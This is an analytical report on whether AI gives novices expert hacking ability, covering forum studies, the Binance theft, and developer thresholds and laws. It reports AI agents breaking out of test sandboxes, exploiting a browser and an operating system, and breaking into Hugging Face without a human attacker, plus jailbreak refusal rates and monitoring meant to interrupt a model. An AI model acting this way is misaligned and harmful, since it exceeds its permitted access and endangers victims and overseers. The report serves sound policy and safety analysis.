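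The way accounts entered the sample could also weaken the link. If Anthropic tends to notice people who are either obviously skilled or asking for something obviously dangerous, the data would be missing unskilled people with harmless-looking requests. Including them would strengthen the correlation, because they are low on both measures. The most skilled attackers may be missing too, if they are better at avoiding a ban.

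Even a perfectly measured correlation wouldn't show whether attackers still need an expert, because the study doesn't compare what people did with AI to what the same people could have done without it. A novice and an expert might both ask for help with a break-in and get similar scores, although only the expert gets in. The most relevant figure would be the number of low-skilled people who used Claude to take over a real network. Guru and colleagues report seeing more low- and mid-skilled people use Claude in live operations, but they don't say how many did so or how many succeeded.

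The researchers think the most dangerous attackers now differ from others in how they connect a model to tools so that it can carry out one stage after another. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100 using 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. That is a good reason not to judge attackers by the number of techniques they use, but it doesn't show that expertise has stopped mattering, because connecting a model to tools in this way can also take skill.

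### What people say on criminal forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They selected 97,895 threads from a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. The threads mentioned AI and started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. The team read 3,203 of them closely, and one researcher looked through more than 20,000 others.

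They found that AI mostly saved time for people who could already program. Beginners got little from it compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. Members repeatedly told one another that you need to know what to ask for and how to recognise a mistake. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. When one member posted instructions for using a model to disguise malicious software, another replied that a security analyst would celebrate if they saw such work.

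AI had made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. These schemes earn very little per attempt, so their operators were already automating whatever they could. Even there, members described a lot of manual editing and supervision.

Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 closely. From January, large numbers of members started using Claude for programming, as ordinary software companies had. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a program with AI but couldn't make money from it.

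In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*, Collier advised industry "don't panic yet." That is a fair summary of the forum evidence, but it has two important gaps.

One gap in this evidence is that the researchers could see only forums that anyone can join, not private groups. A criminal with a profitable method also has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods normally lead to a trade in tools, guides and services, and they found almost no such trade for AI agents. That argument is reasonable for specialised hacking tools, which people have to get from somewhere, but weaker for general-purpose agents, because someone who can tell an agent what to do has less need to buy a guide. Similarly, when forum members asked for AI bots that could browse online marketplaces, others usually told them to use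 the mainstream products.

The other gap is that the data ends about eleven weeks before the hacker described earlier set agents on more than 1,200 websites, and before Bitsight reported a surge in forum discussions of autonomous agents. The study also found that safeguards were slowing beginners down, and that the open-weight models people used instead were much worse. By November 2026, one open-weight model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on simulated networks and did not refuse any requests in AISI's tests. The finding about beginners may have been accurate in July but no longer true by the end of the year.

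The forum study is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's skill grades. To find relevant threads, Hughes and colleagues had a small open-weight model sort them into categories, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. About 80% of the threads it picked were relevant, but it almost always chose the wrong category. Claude's grades are probably better, because it is a much stronger model and had more information about each person. Still, a model that recognises the general subject of a conversation well may be much worse at judging the person who wrote it.

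The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's sample includes only people caught using AI for hacking, while the forums include many people who tried AI and gave up, or who only wanted to run scams. Anthropic also counts someone as getting help if the model contributed to a harmful task, whereas forum members care whether the result works and makes money. It is possible that AI gives beginners a great deal of help and that most of them, at least until mid-2026, still failed to turn it into a successful crime.

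### What a novice can buy

Criminals have long divided the work of an attack among themselves. According to Hughes and colleagues, this began when people who wrote hacking tools sold them to others. The tools were hard to use, so a second business developed to help customers set them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service. Some groups now specialise in breaking into systems and selling the access, while others rent out networks of infected computers. Low-paid staff with almost no technical skill do parts of the work.

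Someone who sells malicious software never has to enter a victim's network, and someone who rents it may never have to program. This division of labor may help explain why so few of Anthropic's banned users asked for help moving through a network.

It also means that an attacker who lacks expertise may be relying on experts who did much of the work in advance. In the ransomware model described earlier, a skilled gang completes all nine steps 6.4% of the time. If the gang bought access that let it skip the first two steps, its chance of completing the rest would be about 21%. If an AI agent then ensured that the gang could move between machines, the chance would rise to about 33%. A novice would probably do worse, but the purchase and the agent would help with different parts of the attack.

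The agents that took over simulated networks in AISI's early tests started with a foothold, which is what access brokers sell. A novice could therefore buy a foothold, use an agent for the middle of the attack and rent the encrypting software for the end. Each part exists separately, but neither the forum study nor Anthropic's analysis shows how many novices combine them, what they pay or how often it works.

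Buying help takes some judgement as well as money. Hughes and colleagues saw an increase in obvious scams on the forums in 2026, often from people pretending to resell access to Claude. A beginner who can't tell a working login from a useless one is easy to cheat. An AI model might help them check what they have bought, but it can't get their money back from an anonymous seller.

Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that technical skill now matters only marginally in ordinary cybercrime. They say small operations often fail to grow because of the boring work of running servers, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. This is probably right about spam and bulk fraud. It is less convincing for attacks on well-defended companies, because criminals have to break in before they can make any money.

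### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account of how the hackers did it.

| Date | What the hackers did |
|---|---|
| June | Got an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, to download a program they had tampered with |
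| September | Interviewed a second engineer for a job that didn't exist and got them to download malicious code |
| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines |
| 29 October | Used one developer's machine and the other's stolen login details to start moving the money |

The hackers prepared for more than four months before making the first transfers, which took four minutes and came from five internet-connected wallets. The sham recruitment included a video meeting with the supposed chief executive of a fictitious company, so the hackers had to keep up a convincing story as well as write malicious code.

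The hackers also benefited from an attempt that partly failed. Binance noticed the June break-in, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the hackers could see who worked on the wallets. Binance told Reuters that it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but a persistent attacker can learn something useful from each failed attempt.

The only AI in the published account belonged to the victim. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* treats this as the main lesson of the theft. That fits Collier's warning that the immediate danger comes from companies adopting poorly secured AI systems. An internal assistant may have access to many machines and files, so an intruder who can give it instructions may not need to break into each one separately. Reuters does not explain exactly what the tool did, so the hackers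 might have managed without it.

The theft shows that one of the most successful criminal groups in the world still spent months planning an operation in which the only known use of AI was a single step. It doesn't prove that such work needs people. The hackers may have used AI to write their code or prepare for the interview without leaving any sign of it, and even if people did all of this themselves, that doesn't show that an AI agent would have failed. Because the group was so experienced, the theft is also weak evidence of what beginners can do.

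### The work after the break-in

Of the tasks that follow a break-in, staying unnoticed seems most likely to still need an expert. Anthropic's banned users wanted help with this most often, but much of that help was with disguising files from security software, which is different from working inside a company for days without making its staff suspicious. Binance's hackers controlled the developers' machines for nine days before the theft. They had also built in a mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went, according to Binance's chief executive, quoted by Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Irregular's evasion tests also suggest that AI is worse at staying unnoticed than at breaking in. Nobody has published a comparison of novices and experts using the same agent against human defenders.

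Choosing a victim has always been a mostly nontechnical task. A criminal who will take money from anyone hardly needs to choose, but a thief who wants billions has to find out which few people can move the money, as Binance's hackers did. Much of this is ordinary research, and a model can do a good deal of it. Neither Anthropic's analysis nor the forum study shows whether AI helps criminals choose more profitable victims.

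Laundering the money takes specialised knowledge, but the thief doesn't need to have it. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hacking at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that the group blamed for the Binance theft quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then take on the risk that someone will trace or freeze the money.

In the first few days the launderers used about 12,000 wallets and made about 40,000 transactions, moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. No person could do this by hand, but Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic, thought they were probably using ordinary automation with human oversight, not an AI agent. Investigators at Chainalysis, another tracing company, said the launderers had prepared their procedures in advance. This is consistent with the forum study, which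 found no market for AI services that help criminals cash out.

Even with this speed, the stolen money was hard to spend. The companies that issue some of the stolen tokens froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and better hacking would not have unfrozen it. Reuters' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports that four weeks after the theft, the launderers were still getting closer to cashing out some of the rest. They had sent more than $600 million through an exchange that the FBI had asked not to help them, though this figure may count some money twice. Most criminals would face fewer obstacles, because a theft this large attracts far more attention than a small ransom.

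Negotiating with a victim depends on persuasion, patience and knowing what the victim can afford. Language models write well, and in one of the extortion cases described earlier, Claude read the victims' financial records to help decide how much to demand. But no one has published a measurement of whether victims pay more often, or pay larger sums, when an AI model negotiates.

Better negotiation could have a large effect. In the ransomware model, about 38 of the 128 successful intrusions a year, or 30%, end in payment. If better negotiation raised that share to 45%, the gangs would collect about 58 ransoms a year without breaking into any more companies. At the 30% rate, they would need about 64 more successful intrusions to collect that many.

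## What developers' frameworks and laws now say

AI developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows what attackers will do with it. Several have committed in advance to extra precautions once a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of certain dangerous abilities. If a company defines its threshold only by attacks that AI carries out alone, a model could give novices an expert's abilities without reaching it.

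### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of hacking capability, High and Critical. Staff test each new model, and a group of company leaders reviews the results and recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

| Level | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|
| High | Protect the model from theft, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model before using it widely inside the company |
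| Critical | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

Test scores rarely show which level a model has reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and EU rules, explains that a poor score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a good score doesn't prove that a model has it. For example, a model that fails beginners' puzzles is very unlikely to be able to take over a company network, but one that solves them all may still be unable to. OpenAI has treated models as having reached a level when it could not rule that out.

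### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's April 2025 text rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations.

A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-days of "all severity levels" and write working exploits for them in many well-protected systems that society depends on. It is also Critical if it can invent a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

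Neither OpenAI's High nor its Critical level for hacking mentions novices or experts. OpenAI chose to leave them out, since it did write its biological thresholds around the user's skill. A model reaches the biological High level if it gives meaningful help to novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, and it can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. For hacking, the stated worry at the High level is that automation will increase the number of attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders, whoever the attackers are.

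OpenAI also seems to use "bottleneck" more broadly than most research on attack chains does. The term could cover anything that keeps operations from growing, including a shortage of staff. A skilled gang that can already complete every step but has time for only 200 attempts a year has a bottleneck in this sense. A model could therefore be rated High because it saves experts labour, even if it doesn't help novices.

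It is less clear whether a model could be rated High for helping people without automating their work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that AI might greatly boost human hackers before it automates anything. But OpenAI introduces its two examples of removing a bottleneck with "including", which leaves room for others. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, from late 2025, describes High more loosely, as either developing working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assisting with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assistance implies that a person is still involved, so OpenAI apparently counts help to human attackers.

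The middle of three tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the phrase about bottlenecks, but adds that the model must give substantial uplift to "small organizations". That is the closest OpenAI comes to specifying who has to benefit. It doesn't settle how skilled they must be, since a small organisation could be ten professional extortionists or three students. The top tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word.

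However, OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the main framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September the company still applied the 2025 definition of Critical to a new model, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, includes an assessment against the Critical level.

### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the uplift against a world without generative AI. The threshold covers extra harm whether it comes from novices, experts or agents working alone. The definition does not mention bottlenecks, although Google DeepMind's researchers based their testing method on them.

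Google's earlier frameworks were more specific. The first, in May 2024, had one level for models that could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks and another for models that could automate opportunistic attacks. In February 2025, Google redefined uplift as cutting the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The present wording is broader than either, so a dangerous model is less likely to fall outside it, but it is much harder to apply because someone has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, criticises the company for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. This criticism is especially relevant here because the threshold has no number.

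Google sets alert thresholds below the capability level it considers dangerous, so that it doesn't discover too late that a model has reached that level. When a model reaches a threshold, Google assesses it more closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in 2025, but Google concluded that it had not reached the dangerous level.

If a model reaches the cyber level, Google must prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before Google releases the model to the public. Google also recommends protecting the model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends no stronger security than this because it expects automated defences to offset some of the danger. Reaching the cyber level does not require Google to halt development.

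Google may also consider other companies' models, reasoning that releasing a model adds little risk if the public can already get an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. This was a practical consideration by November 2026, because the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on simulated networks and refused nothing. Each release of an unprotected model could make the next one easier to justify.

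Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. Anthropic listed hacking among the abilities it would investigate, including whether AI could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated attacks. It committed to testing for this and said it would consider restricting access to models with advanced abilities.

Meta's February 2025 framework was based on outcomes that Meta wanted to prevent. One was the automated end-to-end takeover of a company network protected to the best current standards. Another was the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could fix them. Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled such an outcome, and would not release one that gave significant uplift towards it. A model that merely helped people could therefore still be too dangerous to release, but only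 if it gave significant uplift towards an automated attack.

| Threshold | Help to novices | Help to experts | Attacks without a human | Names bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Possibly | Yes, if it removes a bottleneck | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | No | Yes | No |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Yes, if the added harm is severe | Yes, if the added harm is severe | Yes, if the added harm is severe | No |
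| Anthropic, 2025 | No formal threshold | No formal threshold | No formal threshold | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Only as a step towards automation | Only as a step towards automation | Yes | No |

None of these thresholds directly measures whether a novice with the model can do what used to take an expert. Google came closest in 2024 by using the word "amateur", but later removed the word.

### The first model rated Critical

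OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol also received that rating. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the definition of Critical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for both models on the same tests, so it shows what separated a High model from a Critical one.

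| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average success on those scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Breaking out of software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out what programs do without their source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

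OpenAI retired the capture-the-flag challenges and another set of tests that it had used to identify High models. Models had become too good at them for the scores to show any difference.

The most relevant evidence came from a trial in which OpenAI removed expert guidance. OpenAI says people who use agents to look for flaws normally suggest ideas, point the agent at promising parts of the software and stop it from following dead ends. In this trial, experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser or operating system, and some common tools, but could otherwise only supervise for safety and check the results. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

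Astra broke out of the browser and ran its own code after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

This is strong evidence that a model can do some of the hardest exploit development without a human expert directing it. The one thing the experts did that a novice might not have was notice the missing protections. But a novice would have seen the exploit fail on an ordinary browser and could have told Astra to try again. Turning the exploit into a successful crime would have been harder for a novice, and the trial did not test that step.

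It is less certain whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems and exploits of "all severity levels", but OpenAI's experts reported on one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI seems to have interpreted its definition too broadly, which is safer than interpreting it too narrowly.

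The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) later provided better evidence for the second part of the definition. Both models took over a network that specialists had tried to secure, although nobody was actively defending it.

#### What the rating led to

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company stopped only part of the work. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that in August it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules and held back some larger training runs until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

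In that time the company encrypted stored copies of the model, isolated its test environments and set up monitoring that could interrupt Astra when it did something risky. It concluded that these and other safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations would get the model first and paying customers would follow within days. The rating therefore led to a delay of a few weeks and a more restricted product, but did not prevent the model's release.

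The safeguards still matter a great deal. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made ten would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

For Sol the figure would be over 99%. The actual chance should be lower because attempts are not independent, separate filters also screen requests, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. But the calculation shows why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone.

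### Restricted release and verified defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release. It gave access to a group of large technology and security companies, and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

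A formal threshold is a poor guide to who gets a model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public although no threshold required it to. Five months later, OpenAI sold Astra to ordinary customers, even though it had rated the model Critical and Astra was better at writing exploits than Mythos Preview. The two decisions differ less than they seem to, because the public version of Astra refuses to do much of the work that made Mythos Preview worrying.

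OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and, later, for members of Daybreak, its programme for defenders. In November, it announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* a specialised model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within the limits that researchers set. Defenders can apply for it through Daybreak. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar programme called Fairwind. Google also gave another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to cyber defenders first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

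These programmes grant access based on who someone is and why they want the model, so they don't need to determine whether an attacker is a novice or an expert, since neither should get in. They also shut out some legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The businesses that most need help may be the least likely to apply, because a small online shop with no security staff has nobody to use such a tool.

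A restriction also works only until someone steals the model or another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one.

### Human involvement and damage in the law

Laws on advanced AI mostly let companies choose their own thresholds. They define the risks a company must consider, then require it to publish a framework for managing them. The definitions differ in whether they depend on what people do, how much damage results, or both.

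The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same words. A model may create this risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which covers help to novices, or by greatly increasing the impact that attackers can have, which covers help to experts. The definition sets no minimum amount of damage and does not require the AI to act alone.

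California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acted with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to use much the same definition.

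| Rule | Human involvement | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Covers AI that helps people and AI that automates attacks | No fixed amount, but attacks must be large-scale and sophisticated |
| California's SB 53 | A cyberattack must have no meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's |

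Requiring both conditions leaves out most of the attacks that people have worried about. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 far exceeded California's minimum, but people planned it for months, so it would probably not have met the condition on human oversight even if an AI model had written all of their code. The campaign against online shops came much closer to meeting that condition, since one person gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions. But no single break-in is known to have caused anything like $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face had no human attacker, but nobody has reported losses on that scale from it.

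It is also unclear how much supervision counts as meaningful. The spies who used Claude in 2025 spent a few minutes approving each break-in, which probably counts. Someone who picks a target and then leaves the agent unattended probably has not supervised the attack, though a lawyer could argue that choosing the target was human direction. A novice who watches an agent without understanding what it is doing is a harder case, because watching it doesn't make them able to oversee it.

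The legal damage thresholds also differ from the companies' own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's financial threshold is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the lower legal thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

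### Putting RAND's retest through two frameworks

In RAND's retest, general-purpose agents using Anthropic's models completed every challenge, including attack chains that almost no human participant had finished, for less than $20 in total. Suppose OpenAI or Google had obtained the same result with its own model and had no other evidence about that model.

The agents' results don't exactly fit either of OpenAI's two examples of High capability. The first is automating attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened" targets. The agents clearly automated the attack chains, but RAND's targets probably weren't reasonably hardened, because each had a known solution and nobody defended it. The second is finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. Some challenges involved finding and exploiting flaws, but solving a puzzle doesn't show that a model can find flaws of that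 kind.

The general phrase about removing bottlenecks fits better, since the agents got past the steps that had stopped people. OpenAI would also have struggled to show that a model this capable could not break into better-protected systems. Because it assumes a model has reached a level when it can't rule that out, it would probably have rated the model High and added safeguards before release. The model would not have been Critical, since nothing in the retest involved developing zero-days for many hardened systems or inventing new kinds of attack.

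For Google, the result would be only the first part of a longer calculation. A simple estimate of the extra harm is

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

where N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. RAND's retest suggests that p₁ is high on undefended challenges. It doesn't show what p₁ would be against real companies, and it gives no information about N or D.

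| Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Damage per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% | $50,000 | $450 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | $500,000 | $45 billion |

The model is equally capable in both rows of this invented example, but the added harm differs by a factor of 100. Google's definition also requires help with "high impact" attacks, and 90,000 break-ins at small companies might not qualify even if their total cost were enormous. The retest would therefore be a good reason to raise an alert and study the model further, but it could not show that the model had reached Cyber uplift level 1.

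## How thresholds should treat the bottleneck

Two frameworks can give different results for the same model because they measure different things. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) compared leading developers' hacking thresholds and found little agreement about whose abilities to measure or what to compare them with. Published proposals suggest five main options.

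| What would trigger extra protections | Published example |
|---|---|
| The model helps novices | Microsoft: meaningful help to low- or medium-skilled people in carrying out highly disruptive attacks |
| The model completes attacks without a human | OpenAI's Critical level |
| The model makes experts more productive | OpenAI's 2023 draft: key hacking tasks take less than half the time |
| The model makes successful attacks cheaper | Magic, an AI coding company: finding a zero-day costs an expert a tenth as much |
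| The model improves at the hardest remaining step | RAND: focus measurement on bottleneck tasks |

A developer can use several of these at once. Progress on the hardest step works best as an early warning. A completed attack is stronger evidence, but waiting for one leaves little time to respond.

### Help to novices

Far more people would like to rob a company than know how to hack one, so a model that lets untrained people carry out attacks could add a lot of attackers. A threshold based on how much a model helps novices would measure this directly.

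Amazon's threshold covers help that would let a "moderately skilled" person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. That person isn't a novice in the usual sense, so the wording needs care. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the same definition and calls for a number to go with it.

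Thresholds for cyberattacks could follow research on other weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without an AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) turns developers' wording on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons into criteria for who may take part, what they must achieve and how much the AI must help. The gain must be both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

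Requiring statistical significance can reward a developer for running a small trial. In the earlier example with 40 novices in each group, AI raised completions by about 18 percentage points, but the true effect could have been anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. The model would stay below the threshold because the gain was not statistically significant. If the developer instead had to show that the gain was below 20 points, the same result would trigger protections. If AI made no difference, a trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gain was below 20 points. This requirement is a heavy burden, but it gives developers a reason to run bigger trials.

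*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring how much AI helps a determined user beyond the documents, search engines and software already available. It criticises existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples and missing comparison groups. Fixing those faults makes trials slower, and slowness is the biggest practical problem with this threshold.

### Attacks without a human

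If an attack needs no human labour, money is almost the only limit on how many an attacker can launch. A threshold of no human labour is also easy to test, since an agent either takes over the simulated network or doesn't, and researchers don't need to recruit participants.

Serious harm can start well before full autonomy. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models and found that only one could carry out a complete attack. Its report, *The Offensive Frontier*, says "this is not the threshold for danger", because a model that can do part of an intrusion already saves attackers time and expertise. The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved each break-in themselves, so a threshold that required full autonomy would not have covered their operation.

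A developer could meet this objection by letting a person take part in the test but not give technical advice. The person could choose a target, approve the next step, restart a frozen program or tell the agent to keep trying. If the attack succeeded, it would have needed a human but not an expert. RAND's retest came close to this, although researchers played the unskilled person.

Even this version may trigger too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks, and only two months later an AI took over a simulated company network for the first time.

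### Help to experts

Skilled groups have carried out many of the most damaging attacks, and AI can let them carry out more. If a ransomware gang doubled its 200 attempts a year and still succeeded 6.4% of the time, its break-ins would rise from about 13 to 26. A threshold based only on novices would miss this increase.

However, almost any good coding assistant speeds up experts, including those who defend networks. In Hack The Box's contest, the best AI-assisted teams worked up to 4.1 times as fast as the best human-only teams. If AI caused even half of that difference, general-purpose models would already have crossed the speedup threshold in OpenAI's 2023 draft. OpenAI later dropped that threshold, and Jackson and colleagues found no published reason.

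A better threshold would depend on whether experts can now complete attacks that were previously beyond them. Microsoft's highest level similarly covers models that enable well-resourced experts to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. Testing this is expensive because the participants have to be very good and the tasks have to defeat most of them without AI. But Jackson and colleagues warn that evaluators may underestimate the risk if they leave experts out.

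### The cost of a successful attack

A criminal who wants money may care little whether a novice, an expert or an agent does the work. A cost threshold can cover all three. For example, AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete its cyber range The Last Ones. At an assumed $100 an hour, the expert's attack would cost $2,000, and a tenfold reduction would bring that to $200. An agent that costs $85 per run would average $200 per success if it succeeded in 42.5% of its attempts.

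If the price of using the model then halved, the model would need to succeed in only 21% of attempts, so it would cross the threshold without getting any better at hacking. That is reasonable for bulk crime, because cheaper attempts mean more victims. It makes less sense for an attack on a well-defended ministry, which a cheap model may be unable to finish however much the attacker spends.

It is also hard to know what attacks cost before AI. Gangs don't disclose their spending, and the bill for running a model doesn't include the attacker's time or risk of arrest. As a partial solution, Meta's framework suggests comparing the AI's cost with the black-market price of similar services, which investigators can observe.

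### The hardest remaining step

Aguirre and colleagues advise concentrating on bottleneck tasks, and a developer could use this advice to set an early warning. In the five-step example with one hard step, the developer could raise an alarm when the model increased a beginner's chance of completing that step from 5% to 10%, instead of waiting until a third of attacks succeeded.

A developer that monitors only one step of an attack may choose the wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, but Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every completed run and Sol never did. A developer that measured only the ability to avoid detection, believing it was the bottleneck, would have seen no reason for concern. Attackers can also buy what they need to get past a difficult step.

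Jackson and colleagues propose breaking a threshold into parts, monitoring them together and linking each to several kinds of attack. They would combine the results in a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the estimated probabilities of the others. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can complete a serious attack. A model with that ability would pass a certain bottleneck test 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 30% of the time. If the new model passes, the estimate rises to

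(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If it fails, the estimate falls to about 3%. A developer that had promised to add protections if the estimate exceeded 10% would know in either case whether to add them.

Many of the inputs would be experts' guesses, and a formula can make guesses look more precise than they are. A formula would still be better than saying that a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, which could mean a 1% or a 40% chance.

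### How quickly results go out of date

RAND's trial began in September 2025, and RAND published it in May 2026, eight months later. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every 4.7 months, it grows over eight months by a factor of

2^(8/4.7) ≈ 3.3

| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 4.7 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
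| 4 months | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 months | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |

A developer can allow for the delay by acting early. If it considered ten-hour hacking tasks dangerous and needed eight months to get results, it would have to start adding protections when models could do tasks that take about three hours. Even that might have been too late in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview improved much faster than the trend.

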